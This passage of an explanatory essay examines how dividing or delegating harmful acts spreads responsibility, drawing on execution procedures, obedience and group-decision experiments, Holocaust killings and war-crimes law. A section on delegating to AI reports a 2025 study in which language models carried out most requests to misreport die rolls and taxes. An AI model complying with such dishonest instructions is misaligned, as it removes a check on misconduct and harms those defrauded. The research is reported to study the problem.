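| Operator of Leuchter's main circuit | No | None in the machine | As one of two | Perhaps, half the time |
| Japanese officer at a button | No | None made public | Not publicly | Perhaps, one time in three |
| Florida's primary executioner | Yes | Yes, with the identity confidential | Yes, in confidence | Not alone |

### Small tasks and secret names

Injecting the drugs is only one job in a Florida execution. Other people wash the prisoner, test the equipment, escort the prisoner to the chamber, fasten the restraints, find a vein, mix the chemicals, watch the heart monitors, hold the telephone line and open the curtain for the witnesses. Some teams divide the work further. In *Moral Disengagement in State Executions*, the psychologist Albert Bandura describes a team in which five people strap the prisoner down, one each for the left leg, the right leg, the left arm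 and torso, the right arm and torso, and the head. A guard at San Quentin prison in California who had strapped down prisoners' legs at 126 executions told an interviewer, "I never pulled the trigger. I wasn't the executioner."

Small tasks can still decide how a prisoner dies. In Missouri in 1995, staff fastened the straps on Emmitt Foster so tightly that the drugs stopped circulating. According to the commentary printed with Leuchter's manual, the coroner had to enter the chamber and have the straps loosened, and Foster died half an hour after the execution began. In Florida in 2006, the needle went through Angel Diaz's vein. Prison Legal News reports that the anaesthetic never reached his bloodstream properly and that he took 34 minutes to die. This could have happened even if the person who pushed the plunger made no mistake. Governor Jeb Bush halted executions and appointed a commission,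 and the state had revised its procedure by the time the Florida Supreme Court ruled on it in 2007.

After a failure like this, an investigator would want to know who placed the needle and whether they were competent to do it. Florida requires that person to have a recognised qualification, such as a nursing licence. Under state law, however, giving a lethal injection is not the practice of medicine, nursing or pharmacy. The state therefore relies on the training that a licence certifies, but a licensing board may have little ground to discipline someone who did the job badly. Florida also keeps the identities of the executioners, and of team members with medical qualifications, confidential.

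Outsiders have sometimes discovered that the people involved were poorly qualified. Several states had bought Leuchter's equipment before it emerged in 1990 that he had no formal engineering qualifications. In 2006 a Missouri prisoner, Michael Taylor, challenged the state's method in federal court, which allowed his lawyers to question the surgeon who mixed the drugs. The surgeon, whose name the state had kept secret, admitted to being dyslexic and sometimes confusing numbers, and had given some prisoners half the intended dose of anaesthetic.

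States usually defend this secrecy by saying that execution staff would otherwise face harassment or threats. That is a serious reason to keep names out of newspapers, but a much weaker reason to conceal someone's training or errors, or to withhold their identity from a judge. The Missouri surgeon testified anonymously, and the court still learned what it needed to know about the doses. A state could also give each team member a number, use those numbers in the logs, and leave the list of names with a court, much as the office running a blinded drug trial keeps the record of what each syringe contains.

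Internal logs can be useful even if they don't name anyone. In February 2026, Rudenstine, the lawyer for Ronald Heath, asked the US Supreme Court to take Heath's case. Heath's execution was to be Florida's twentieth in twelve months. *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026) cited the corrections department's own newly public records to challenge how officials had carried out earlier executions. There are no such records to show which of Leuchter's operators had been in control.

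### Moral disengagement

Bandura wanted to explain how otherwise considerate people can take part in an execution. He argues that moral standards restrain people only when activated, and that people have ways of keeping their standards inactive. He calls this *moral disengagement* and lists eight mechanisms.

Three of them change how the act looks: people give it a worthy purpose, describe it in bland language, or compare it with something worse, such as the prisoner's own crime. Two obscure the person's own part in it, and another plays down the suffering it causes. In the remaining two, people treat the victim as less than human or blame the victim for what is happening.

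Two mechanisms obscure a person's part in an execution, *displacement* and *diffusion* of responsibility. Someone who displaces responsibility passes it to an authority. "It's not up to me to say yea or nay," one guard said. "That's for the judges and juries." Someone who diffuses it spreads it among colleagues, as members of the strap-down team can. The difference matters for institutional design because displacement works even for a person acting alone. Florida's primary executioner can hardly share the act of pushing a syringe, but can still point to the team warden, the governor and the court. Removing the extra buttons from an execution machine would not remove that excuse.

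People can also displace responsibility in a circle. The guard holds the jury responsible, while jurors, according to Bandura, tell themselves that the sentencing instructions compelled their decision, that appeal judges will really decide, and that the execution will probably never happen. Bandura quotes a retiring warden who thought there would be fewer executions if jurors had to draw straws for which of them would pull the switch.

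Some of these statements are true, however, so it would be a mistake to treat them all as psychological defences. The guard did not choose the sentence and could not have changed it, and a person who straps down one leg has done less than the person who injects the drugs. People go wrong when they take "I did only a small part" to mean "I did nothing", as the San Quentin guard came close to doing.

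### The 2005 study of prison staff

Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo tested these ideas in *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process* (2005), a study of about 246 staff at penitentiaries in three Southern states. They assessed three groups on the eight mechanisms: execution teams, who carried out the killing; support teams, who comforted the families of the victim and the prisoner; and a comparison group of guards who had no part in executions.

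The execution teams scored highest on moral, social and economic justifications for the death penalty, on disavowing personal responsibility, and on dehumanising the prisoner. The support teams rejected moral disengagement more firmly than the uninvolved guards did.

This fits Bandura's theory that people who have to kill need to disengage more. But nobody assigned the staff to their groups at random, so at least three other explanations remain. Guards who already thought murderers deserved to die may have been more willing to join an execution team. Wardens may have picked such guards. Or people who could not see executions that way may have tried the job and left, so the researchers met only those who stayed.

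Bandura reports that support staff shifted towards disengagement as they took part in more executions, and attributes this to their hearing victims' families describe the murders. This is slight evidence against the idea that the groups simply started out different. It shows an effect of experience if the same individuals changed their minds, but if the researchers compared newer staff with more experienced staff, the pattern could also have arisen because the people most troubled by executions had quit.

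The study is even less informative about whether to divide the work, because it compared people who execute with people who do not. Testing whether splitting the strap-down among five people makes each of them feel less responsible would require comparing such a team with one where a single guard fastens all the straps.

### Staff who are still distressed

High disengagement scores do not show that executioners feel fine. Some told the researchers that the work got easier with repetition, but this troubled one of them. The first execution had affected him badly and the next two or three had not: "It affected me that it didn't affect me." Another compared his life to a switch, which he turned on when he arrived at work and off when he left. Someone who needs to do that is presumably suppressing some distress. The people most troubled by the work may also have the most reason to justify it,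 in which case distress and disengagement would tend to rise together.

Japan's buttons have not removed the distress either. An officer told Nippon.com that hanging feels like killing someone with one's own hands and "haunts our dreams for years to come". In an interview carried by Malay Mail (2018), Sakamoto, a former officer, said that those who carry out executions remember the prisoner's body temperature, breathing and words, and that they received no counselling. He put the price of a human life at ¥100,000, which equals the allowance for five officers.

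Memories of a prisoner's body temperature come from the officers who held the prisoner, put on the handcuffs and hood, or placed the noose, not from those who pressed a button in another room. These officers also supervise death row prisoners' exercise and baths, so they may have known the prisoner for years. Staff in the American study said that not knowing the prisoners made the job easier. Japan's procedure leaves three people unsure who opened the trapdoor, but the officer who tightened the rope has no such doubt about their own part.

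The buttons may still help the three people who press them, but interviews without a comparison group can't show whether they do, and the same is true of the blank round. Prisons are unlikely to randomly assign staff to kill alone or in a group, so the clearest evidence on how sharing responsibility affects people comes from laboratory experiments with much milder harms.

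## Experiments on people who share a harmful act

Between August 1961 and May 1962, the American psychologist Stanley Milgram put 780 volunteers through versions of an experiment in which they seemed to give a stranger electric shocks. Milgram (1963) describes a generator with 30 marked levels, from 15 to 450 volts. An experimenter ordered the volunteer, the "teacher", to use it on a "learner" in a supposed study of memory. The generator was fake, and the learner worked for Milgram. In the standard version, the learner cried out from the next room.

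In one version of Milgram's obedience experiment, 25 of 40 participants went all the way to 450 volts. Milgram ran 23 versions, and in several of them the "teacher", the participant told to give the shocks, was joined by other people. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) checked the results against Milgram's handwritten data sheets.

| Version | Continued to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Standard: the participant gives the shocks alone | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
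| The participant reads out the words while another teacher gives the shocks | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| Two other teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Two other teachers press the participant to go on | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |
| Three teachers each propose a level, and the lowest proposal counts | 7 of 40 (17.5%) |
| The participant chooses every level, with no orders | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

The other teachers were also working for Milgram. When one of them gave the shocks, only three of the 40 participants refused to keep assisting. This version is the closest to a strap-down team, but none of the ten social psychology textbooks that Haslam and colleagues surveyed mentions it.

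The assistant had a smaller task and a willing colleague, and could reasonably think that the colleague would continue without help. It is hard to say which of these features made the difference. The colleague's willingness is probably not the whole explanation, because two teachers who actively urged the participant on raised the figure only to 72.5%. Milgram did not test the other two features separately.

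People were also much more likely to refuse when the others in their group refused first than when they were alone. So adding people to a harmful task doesn't automatically make it easier to do. The effect depends on what the added people do and, as the lowest-proposal version suggests, on the rule for combining their choices. In that version, any participant could keep the shocks low alone, and few let them reach the maximum. But the experimenter also gave no orders to increase the shocks, and the absence of orders drastically reduces obedience by itself, so the veto may explain only part of the result.

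Critics have found many problems with these experiments. Many participants seem to have suspected that the shocks were fake. Tape recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond the four scripted prompts. Milgram designed new versions as he went along, changing several things at once and testing only 20 or 40 people in each. Researchers also dispute whether "obedience" is the right word for what participants did, and attempts to replicate the experiments have had mixed results. Comparisons between versions could still be valid if suspicion were equally common in all of them, but Milgram's notes suggest that some versions were less believable than others.

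### Eight people and eight mice

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) avoided the problem of fake harm by using real mice. They told 252 participants, mostly students in Bonn, that a young, healthy mouse would live for about two years if saved, and showed them a video of mice dying in a gas chamber. Each participant could take €10 and have mice killed, or take nothing.

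In one condition, 124 people each decided alone whether to kill one mouse. In the other, 128 people decided in groups of eight, at the same time and without communicating. Each group had eight mice, and all eight died if even one member chose to kill. Members who chose to kill got €10 each and the others got nothing, whatever the rest of the group did.

Of those deciding alone, 46.0% chose to kill. In the groups, 58.6% did, and every mouse died. (The laboratory had bred the mice for research that could not use them, and would otherwise have gassed them all. Participants learned this only afterwards.)

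Every mouse would probably have died even if group members had behaved exactly like people deciding alone, because the mice survived only if all eight members refused. The chance of that in any one group would have been 0.54 to the eighth power, or 0.7%, which gives an 89% chance that no mouse survived across the 16 groups. If the rule had instead required all eight members to agree before any mouse died, the same people would have killed the mice in only 0.2% of groups.

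The 12.6-percentage-point rise in the share of people who chose to kill measures the change in individual behaviour. The rise is statistically significant, but with a sample of this size the true figure could be anywhere from almost zero to about 25 points.

### What a refusal is worth

A participant in a group is pivotal only if the other seven all refuse. Suppose each of the seven kills with probability 0.46, the rate among people deciding alone. Then all seven refuse with probability

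0.54⁷ ≈ 0.013.

So one person's refusal saves the mice about 1.3% of the time, and costs that person €10 every time.

Falk and colleagues turn this into a simple model. Let the benefit of €10 be 1, let *c* be the moral cost to a participant of the eight mice dying, and let *p* be the probability that the participant is pivotal. Taking the money gives a payoff of 1 − *c*, because the mice then certainly die. Refusing gives −(1 − *p*)*c* on average, because the mice still die unless everyone else refuses too. A participant who cares only about consequences therefore takes the money whenever *c* is no more than 1/*p*.

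Someone deciding alone has a *p* of 1, so refusing makes sense if they value the mice at more than €10. At a *p* of 0.013, they would have to value the mice at more than about €750.

| Chance that each of the other seven kills | Chance that one refusal saves the mice | Mice saved by one refusal, on average | Value of eight mice above which refusing is worth €10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70% | 5.6 | €14 |
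| 25% | 13% | 1.1 | €75 |
| 46% (as when deciding alone) | 1.3% | 0.11 | €750 |
| 58.6% (as in the groups) | 0.2% | 0.02 | €4,800 |

The third column matters because a group had eight mice at stake and a person alone had one. If the others are fairly likely to refuse, refusing in a group saves more mice on average than refusing alone. The incentive to refuse disappears only when a participant expects a good number of the others to kill, and then it disappears quickly. Each person who chooses to kill for this reason makes it more reasonable for the others to do the same.

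In the model, a group member can care about the mice as much as someone deciding alone and still take the money, because refusing would achieve so little. If being in a group made people feel less guilty, *c* would fall, and they would kill more readily even when they believed that their choice mattered just as much.

Falk and colleagues measured *p* by asking group members how likely it was that all seven others had refused. People who gave lower estimates were more likely to have killed (rank correlation −0.54). This fits the rational explanation, but participants answered just after choosing, and those who had taken the money had a motive to say that the others surely had too. People also tend to assume that others are like themselves, which would produce the same correlation.

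To check for self-serving answers, Falk and colleagues asked 87 uninvolved people to make the same estimate for a later version of the experiment. Their average answer was about the same as the participants', so excuse-making doesn't seem to have distorted the average much. It could still explain some of the differences between individuals.

Participants greatly overestimated their chance of being pivotal. A quarter put it above 35%, when it was really around 0.2%. Falk and colleagues estimate that if participants had known the true odds, nearly everyone who cared about consequences would eventually have killed. But of those who were certain that refusing could not save the mice, 17.9% refused anyway.

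### The charity version

The same team repeated the comparison with money for children with cancer. Each participant could keep €10 or let a charity have €15, and in groups of eight, one person keeping the money cancelled the group's entire €120 donation. Of 121 people deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% of 120 people in groups. The gap of nearly 19 percentage points is larger than the one in the mouse experiment, and the statistical evidence for it is stronger.

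Participants then unexpectedly got a second round. Selfish choices rose by another 12.5 points in the groups, whose members had just learned that somebody had destroyed the donation, but barely changed among people deciding alone. A one-off experiment may therefore underestimate selfish choices in an organisation where people repeatedly share the same decision and learn the outcome.

In another version, 240 people in groups of eight chose one after another, and each could see how many before them had taken the money. Once somebody had destroyed the donation, almost everyone who followed took the money too, knowing for certain that their choice could no longer affect the donation. Overall, 72.1% of participants took the money, and only two of the 30 donations survived.

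### Feeling less in control

Detecting a change in feeling requires a task in which a person's own act has the same effect whether or not someone else is there. Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues (2018) tried to design one in *Losing Control in Social Situations*. Participants lost between 1 and 30 points if they pressed a button to stop an inflating balloon, and 80 to 99 if they let it burst. In half the rounds, a partner could stop the balloon instead, and the participant then lost nothing. The partner was really a computer program that usually left the participant to stop the balloon.

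After each round, participants rated their control over the number of points they had lost, from 1 to 8. Beyer and colleagues looked only at rounds where the participant had pressed the button. Among 20 people in a brain scanner, ratings were about half a point lower when the partner could have acted (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.95). The earlier *Beyond self-serving bias* (2017), by largely the same team, found the same drop and also a weaker electrical response in the brain to the outcome.

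Beyer and colleagues think that wondering what the partner will do makes it harder to decide when to act, which weakens the sense of *agency*, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. If so, people who share a task may feel less responsible even when they aren't looking for an excuse. But the effect is small, and the participants were mostly losing their own points, not hurting anyone. Their ratings may also have been partly accurate, because the partner could have prevented the loss and so the outcome depended a little less on them.

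The other potential actor may not need to be human. Ciardo et al. (2020), in *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency*, ran a similar task with a robot and, for comparison, a passive air pump. They attribute people's reduced sense of control to seeing the robot as something that acts on intentions.

### Acting under orders

An executioner can share responsibility with the person who gave the order as well as with colleagues. In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016) tested how orders affect the sense of agency by having people estimate the delay between a movement and its result. People judge this delay to be shorter when they moved deliberately than when something else moved them, so a longer estimate suggests a weaker sense of agency. These estimates are harder to fake than answers to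 a direct question.

Women took part in pairs and swapped roles halfway through. One woman in each pair pressed a key, and a tone sounded a fraction of a second later. Depending on the group, she could earn 5 pence per press by taking it from her partner or by giving her partner a painful electric shock. Sometimes she chose freely, and sometimes an experimenter stood beside her and told her what to do.

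Across the 58 women whose data the researchers kept, the average estimate of the delay was 370 milliseconds after free choices and 437 after orders. The estimate after orders was about the same as when the experimenter pushed the woman's finger onto the key. In a second experiment, 20 women also rated how responsible they felt. The average was 87% with a free choice, 35% under orders, and 18% when somebody else moved their finger.

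Orders lengthened the estimates even in rounds where nobody got hurt, so the effect seems to come from being told what to do rather than from a wish to disown the harm. The longer estimates do not show that the women were less responsible. Caspar and colleagues say that society can still expect people to resist a bad order, and suggest that the law could pay more attention to the people who give such orders.

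But the people who give orders may not feel fully responsible either. In *Only giving orders?* (2018), Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard had one participant command another. The participants who obeyed again gave longer estimates than when they chose freely, and the commanders' sense of agency fell too. If so, separating a decision from its execution can leave each person feeling that the other one did it.

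An outside team in Utrecht has replicated the basic effect, at a smaller size. In *Obedience induces agentic shifts by increasing the perceived time between own action*, Akyüz, Marien and colleagues (2024) ran the money version of the experiment online, with recorded orders and no experimenter present. Participants were never victims, which removed revenge as a motive, and half of them received orders before they had a free choice. Among the 42 people analysed, the average estimate was 370 milliseconds under orders and 348 with a free choice. The gap of 21 milliseconds is about a third of the original 67. Akyüz and colleagues think noise from testing people at home may have shrunk the effect. They did not check whether participants believed the victim was real.

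### Handing the choice to someone else

Sharing an act also affects how other people assign blame. Bartling and Fischbacher measured this in *Shifting the Blame* (2012) with groups of four students. Player A could give everyone 5 points, or give A and B 9 each and the other two 1 each. A could also hand the decision to B, who then had to choose between the same two splits. Afterwards, one of the other two could give up 1 point to take up to 7 points away from anyone in the group.

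When A made the unfair choice directly, A lost 4.27 points on average. When A delegated and B made the unfair choice, A lost only 1.31 points and B lost 3.96. The players who received less knew that A had delegated and could have guaranteed a fair split, but they still directed about three-quarters of the punishment at B.

Bartling and Fischbacher propose measuring responsibility by how much each person's move raised the probability of the unfair result. At the start of the game, that probability was about 39%, based on how people in the experiment played. Delegating raised it to 40%, because B was unfair 40% of the time, and B's unfair choice then raised it to 100%. On this measure, A bears about 2% of the responsibility. The players assigned A about a quarter of the punishment, so they seem to have blamed A for passing up the chance to be fair. Even so, the measure predicts punishment better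 than theories based on unequal outcomes or bad intentions.

People took advantage of this. When punishment was possible, 56% of A players delegated, compared with 17% when nobody could punish, and those who delegated earned more on average than those who made either choice themselves. Blame followed the same pattern when 96 other students played ten rounds, and A players delegated more in the later rounds. Bartling and Fischbacher also describe a differently designed experiment by Coffman (2011) in which people escaped some punishment by acting through an intermediary.

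Some A players could delegate only to a die. If the roll produced the unfair outcome, A lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 when A made the unfair choice directly. So A avoided about a third of the punishment by delegating to a die, which nobody could blame, and more than two-thirds by delegating to a person.

### Delegating to AI

An AI system falls somewhere between the die and the person, since it can carry out a dishonest plan but has no points to lose. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on whether people cheat more when they delegate to a machine. In the first, 597 people rolled a die ten times in private and earned 1 to 6 cents per roll, depending on the number reported. Some reported the numbers themselves, while the others used one of three methods to tell a machine how to report.

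| How the number gets reported | Share of people who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant reports it | 95% |
| The participant writes a rule for each number on the die | 75% |
| The participant picks example data to train the machine | 50% |
| The participant sets a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

A second experiment let 801 participants decide whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty was almost the same as in the first experiment. The differences are far larger than the effect of groups in the mouse experiment.

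Delegating the report to a machine and giving it vague instructions each seem to reduce honesty. Honesty falls by 20 points even when people write rules such as "if the die shows 2, report 6" and so know precisely what the lie is. It falls by another 60 as the instructions become vaguer. Someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to say "lie", and can leave the machine to work out how to make the profit. The dial lets people avoid spelling out what they are asking for, whereas a blank round hides what a shooter did. The comparison between dial and rules is imperfect because a dial with seven positions offers different choices from a set of rules, but changing the labels at its ends made little difference.

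Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a large language model (an AI system that works with text). About a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, and people did not ask for more cheating from the model than from the human. But the models complied more often. In the die task and a later one about tax, human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40% of the requests for full cheating, although they were paid to comply. The models carried out about 95% in the die task and 60% in the tax task.

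A human subordinate therefore provides a second chance to stop a bad instruction, such as the order to destroy the squirrels at Schiphol. Replacing the subordinate with a compliant machine removes that chance.

Warnings helped, but general ones helped only a little. A reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity worked less well than an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions. A company can't easily write such a specific ban for every task. The four models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which have long since been replaced, so the exact rates are out of date. GPT-4 was the oldest and responded best to the warnings, so safety did not improve with newer models in this group.

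The same team used the tax task to try to replicate the result in a more realistic setting. Participants earned money and declared it for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. The gap between human and machine agents appeared again. This time people also asked for slightly more cheating from machines, intending them to declare 82.9% of income, compared with 85.0% for human agents.

### Whether being identifiable helps

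If people behave worse because they can hide in a group, making each person's contribution visible should make them behave better. None of these experiments tested this directly by having people share the same act with and without their names attached, and the indirect evidence is not very encouraging.

In the balloon task, participants always knew who had stopped the balloon, and still felt less in control. In the charity version where people chose in turn, the first person to choose selfishly was visibly responsible for destroying the donation, though they remained anonymous. Falk and colleagues suggest that this may have restrained the people who went first. In the first round, 43.3% of them were selfish, about the same as people deciding alone. In the second round, 76.7% were selfish, even though they were just as visible. By then, most of those who had held back had seen someone else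 destroy the donation anyway.

The possibility of punishment seems to deter unfair choices better than visibility alone. In a version of Bartling and Fischbacher's game without delegation, everyone knew that player A was responsible for an unfair split. Only 35% of A players chose the fair split when nobody could punish them, compared with 63% when the other players could. When punishment was possible, also letting A delegate the choice to player B hardly changed how often the split was fair (61%), but the punishment for an unfair split often fell mainly on B.

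## The Einsatzgruppen shootings and the trials that followed

The Einsatzgruppen were four mobile units of SS men and police that followed the German army into the Soviet Union in June 1941, with orders to kill Jews and communist officials. Otto Ohlendorf, an economist, led Einsatzgruppe D in the south for a year. In that time its 400 to 500 men killed about 90,000 people, most of them Jews. He told American investigators in his *Affidavit concerning the organization of the Einsatzgruppen* (1945) that he never let individuals shoot on their own, but ordered several men to fire at once "in order to avoid direct, personal responsibility".

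Two months later, in January 1946, he testified for the prosecution at the main Nuremberg trial. According to the transcript in PHDN's *The testimony of Otto Ohlendorf, Einsatzgruppe D*, he gave a second reason for the volleys. He wanted the men to act on orders, in a military manner, so that they "should not have to make a decision of their own". He objected to commanders who had victims shot one by one in the back of the neck, which he considered an immense psychological burden for both victims and killers. He also recalled that Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, assembled the men in late summer 1941 and told them that the responsibility was his and Hitler's alone.

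Ohlendorf's men could therefore pass responsibility sideways to each other and upwards to Himmler, which are Bandura's diffusion and displacement.

### What the volleys could hide

A volley conceals who killed a victim only if several men aim at the same person, and often they did not. *Pushed to their psychological limits*, by Klee, Dressen and Riess, collects statements by the killers, including one by a policeman named Tögel who served in one of Ohlendorf's units. Tögel described ten victims at a time standing at the edge of a well, facing a squad of ten. A member of Einsatzgruppe C said explicitly that each man in his squad had to shoot one person.

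The number of victims also made it impossible for the men to keep doubting that they had killed. If everyone in Einsatzgruppe D, including drivers and clerks, had taken an equal share, each would have killed about 200 people. A man might be unsure about one particular death, but he could hardly believe that he had killed nobody, as a soldier whose rifle may hold a blank can. When someone survived a volley, the unit leader or a man he chose had to fire the last shot alone.

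Commanders also rotated the shooters and divided up the work. The squad at the well changed many times, and Tögel said that because of the psychological pressure he could not remember how often he had stood there. At Babi Yar, a ravine near Kiev where the Germans shot 33,771 Jews in two days in September 1941, Ukrainian auxiliaries made people undress and policemen called "packers" made them lie down on the bodies. Kurt Werner, one of the marksmen, shot for part of the morning, then loaded magazines, and in the afternoon led people to the edge. Rotation gave him a rest from shooting while involving him in almost every stage of the killing.

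In the spring of 1942 Himmler ordered the units to kill women and children in gas vans, sealed lorries that piped exhaust fumes into the back. August Becker, who inspected the vans, said that his superior, Walter Rauff, had told him the stress on the firing squads was no longer bearable. A driver could now kill up to 30 people by running the engine, without watching them die. But the men still had to unload the bodies, and Becker warned Rauff in May 1942 that this was doing them enormous psychological damage. Ohlendorf testified that his units disliked the vans because burying the victims was such an ordeal. According to a June 1942 letter to Rauff, three vans used elsewhere had "processed" 97,000 people since December.

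Most of this evidence comes from killers who, when speaking to investigators, had good reason to emphasize their own suffering and their orders. Becker's warning is more reliable on this point because he wrote it to his superior during the killing.

### The offer at Józefów

Major Wilhelm Trapp, who commanded Reserve Police Battalion 101, let some of his men decide whether to take part in a shooting, a decision that Ohlendorf wanted to spare his own men. The historian Christopher Browning reconstructed what happened from the interrogations of 210 former members of the battalion, which had about 500 men. They were mostly working-class men from Hamburg, with an average age of 39. *One Day in Jozefow* (Browning, 1991) describes Trapp addressing them in tears at dawn on 13 July 1942. He told them they were to shoot about 1,500 Jewish women, children and old people from the Polish village of Józefów,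 then said that any of the older men who did not feel up to it could step out. One man did, and his captain began to berate him. Trapp silenced the captain, and ten or twelve others stepped out too.

The procedure did almost nothing to obscure the remaining men's responsibility. In the first company, each policeman was paired face to face with the person he was going to shoot, walked with them into the forest, and fired into their neck when a sergeant gave the signal. The men fired together, yet each knew exactly whom he had killed. Over the day more of them dropped out by asking to stop, missing on purpose, or trying to look busy near the trucks. Browning's *Ordinary Men*, excerpted in 2024, estimates that perhaps 10%, and certainly no more than 20%, did not become killers.

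These men suffered fairly little for refusing. A lieutenant who had asked for another assignment the evening before went home to Hamburg that November and was later promoted. Another man who did not shoot got unpleasant duties and no promotion. Browning reports that in 45 years of trials, no defendant or lawyer had documented a case in which refusing to kill unarmed civilians led to the dire punishment defendants said they had feared.

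Browning attributes the others' participation partly to conformity and concern for their careers. One man said he hadn't wanted his comrades to think he was a coward. Most of Milgram's participants stopped once two fellow teachers had refused. But the dozen men who stepped forward at Józefów were only about one in forty of the battalion, and anyone who joined them had to do so in front of everyone else.

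Division of labour mattered more in the months that followed. The battalion mainly cleared ghettos and guarded cordons, while auxiliaries from prisoner-of-war camps did much of the violence and the victims died out of sight at Treblinka. Decades later, men who could not hide their horror at Józefów spoke of these operations with detachment: "I was only in the police cordon there." The same men killed directly at Józefów and then indirectly, but comparing the two does not isolate the effect of dividing the labour, because Józefów came first and Browning thinks that it had also hardened them.

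### Goldhagen's objection

Daniel Goldhagen, who wrote *Hitler's Willing Executioners*, thinks that obedience and peer pressure explain very little. In *The "Willing Executioners"/"Ordinary Men" Debate* (Goldhagen, Browning and Wieseltier, 1996), he argues that the killers acted willingly because they shared Hitler's view of Jews and believed the killing was just. If those pressures were enough, he says, the same men would have killed any group on command, and he is confident that they would not have killed the Danes or everyone who lived in Munich. He also argues that those pressures do not explain why men volunteered for shootings, took souvenir photographs, or were cruel when nobody had told them to be.

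His strongest example is a death march from the Helmbrechts camp near the end of the war. One of Himmler's adjutants ordered the guards to stop killing prisoners. Over three weeks, the guards killed 275 of the 580 Jewish women anyway, and none of the roughly 600 non-Jewish women who had set out with them.

Browning replies that men from Battalion 101 killed non-Jews too. In January 1943, some of them were on their way to the cinema when they heard that Poles had shot a German policeman. They went to a nearby village, killed twelve to fifteen elderly Poles, burned the village down, and then went to the film. He also points to fourteen young Luxembourgers in the battalion, who had not grown up with German antisemitism but seem to have behaved like everyone else. This second argument is weaker because it rests on one witness's detailed account and on the fact that nobody remembered the Luxembourgers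 refusing.

Helmbrechts is strong evidence that beliefs about the victims mattered, since the same guards oversaw both groups and their orders forbade the killing. It does not show that every man at Józefów needed such beliefs to shoot. A man can think a killing is right and still find it unbearable to continue, so Goldhagen could be correct about why the men killed and Ohlendorf about why he used volleys. The volleys were probably not essential, though. Other Einsatzgruppen, some of whose leaders preferred the neck shot, reported more deaths than Ohlendorf's did, although he thought their figures were exaggerated.

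### The defence of superior orders

The Allies rejected Himmler's assurance in the rules they wrote for the Nuremberg trials. A superior's order did not free a defendant from responsibility, although the judges could treat it as a reason for a lighter sentence.

Ohlendorf himself went on trial in September 1947, as the main defendant in a case against Einsatzgruppen leaders. Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume IV* shows that the prosecution used his affidavit as an exhibit, so his account of how he had helped his men avoid responsibility became evidence of his own responsibility. Nobody had to establish which man had shot whom, because his units had reported their totals to him, and he had read the reports and taken the figure of 90,000 from them.

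Ohlendorf argued that he had been coerced. According to the transcript in PHDN's *The Einsatzgruppen Case*, he called himself "a wheel in a low position, relatively, of a great machinery". The prosecutor, James Heath, answered that an order can reduce guilt only if it overcame the defendant's own will, because someone who agreed with the killing would have needed no coercion. Ohlendorf would therefore have lost the mitigation if he called the order moral, but calling it immoral would have meant admitting that he had knowingly done something terrible 90,000 times. He said that the order was wrong but refused to say whether it was immoral, because he did not think he was entitled to judge a statesman.

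The tribunal sentenced him to death, and the Americans hanged him in June 1951. The later Nuremberg trials produced 25 death sentences, but the authorities carried out only 12, according to The Holocaust Chronicle's *1946*.

Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), allows a narrow defence of superior orders. The defendant must have had a legal duty to obey and must not have known that the order was unlawful, and the order must not have been manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so the defence applies only to war crimes. A defendant who acted under threat of death can plead duress instead, but the threat must have been real, so Browning's finding about the lack of punishments is relevant to that plea.

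### Eichmann and distance from the killing

Adolf Eichmann worked much further from the shooting pits. The International Crimes Database's *Attorney General v. Adolf Eichmann* explains that he oversaw the deportation of Jews. He, too, said that he had only followed orders, but a court in Jerusalem convicted him in 1961 on all 15 counts. Browning describes how officials who scheduled trains or compiled lists could do their part without confronting the killing.

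The judges did not accept that distance reduced Eichmann's guilt. Time's *Israel Judgment Day* quotes their view that the responsibility of a person who delivers a victim to death "may even be greater" than that of the killer. They also held that in crimes with many participants at many levels, responsibility generally increases as one moves away from the man who holds the weapon and towards the higher levels of command. In sentencing Eichmann, they treated each train that carried a thousand people to an extermination site as a thousand murders.

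The principle makes sense if people further from the killing had more power over it. When a policeman at Józefów refused to shoot, somebody else usually did it instead, whereas an official who organised deportations affected thousands of people at a time. But a junior clerk who typed the timetables was also far from the killing and had little say in it. The judges' reference to levels of command suggests they would not have held the clerk more responsible than the shooter.

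### Command responsibility

Eichmann had organised the deportations. Under the doctrine of *command responsibility*, a superior can also be guilty of crimes he neither ordered nor helped commit, if he failed to control the subordinates who committed them.

The best-known early case is the trial of Tomoyuki Yamashita, the Japanese general who commanded in the Philippines at the end of the Second World War. His troops killed and raped huge numbers of civilians. In December 1945, an American military commission in Manila sentenced him to death for failing in his duty to control them. He said that he had not known of the crimes, that the American advance had broken his communications, and that much of the killing in Manila was done by naval troops he could not direct. The commission reasoned that when crimes were so widespread, a commander had to make an effective attempt to discover and stop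 them.

The US Supreme Court let the sentence stand without reviewing the evidence. Justice Frank Murphy, dissenting, objected that the charge did not allege that Yamashita had known of the atrocities. He wrote that American forces had done all they could to disorganise Yamashita's army, and that the prosecution was now condemning him for its disorganisation. The scale of the crimes is some evidence that a general knew of them, but much weaker evidence if he could not communicate with his troops.

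Later law made knowledge an explicit part of the rule. For a military commander, Article 28 of the Rome Statute requires three main elements:

1. **Effective control.** The commander had real power over the people who committed the crimes, beyond a position on an organisation chart.
2. **Knowledge, or reason to know.** The commander knew that they were committing crimes or about to do so, or should have known in the circumstances.
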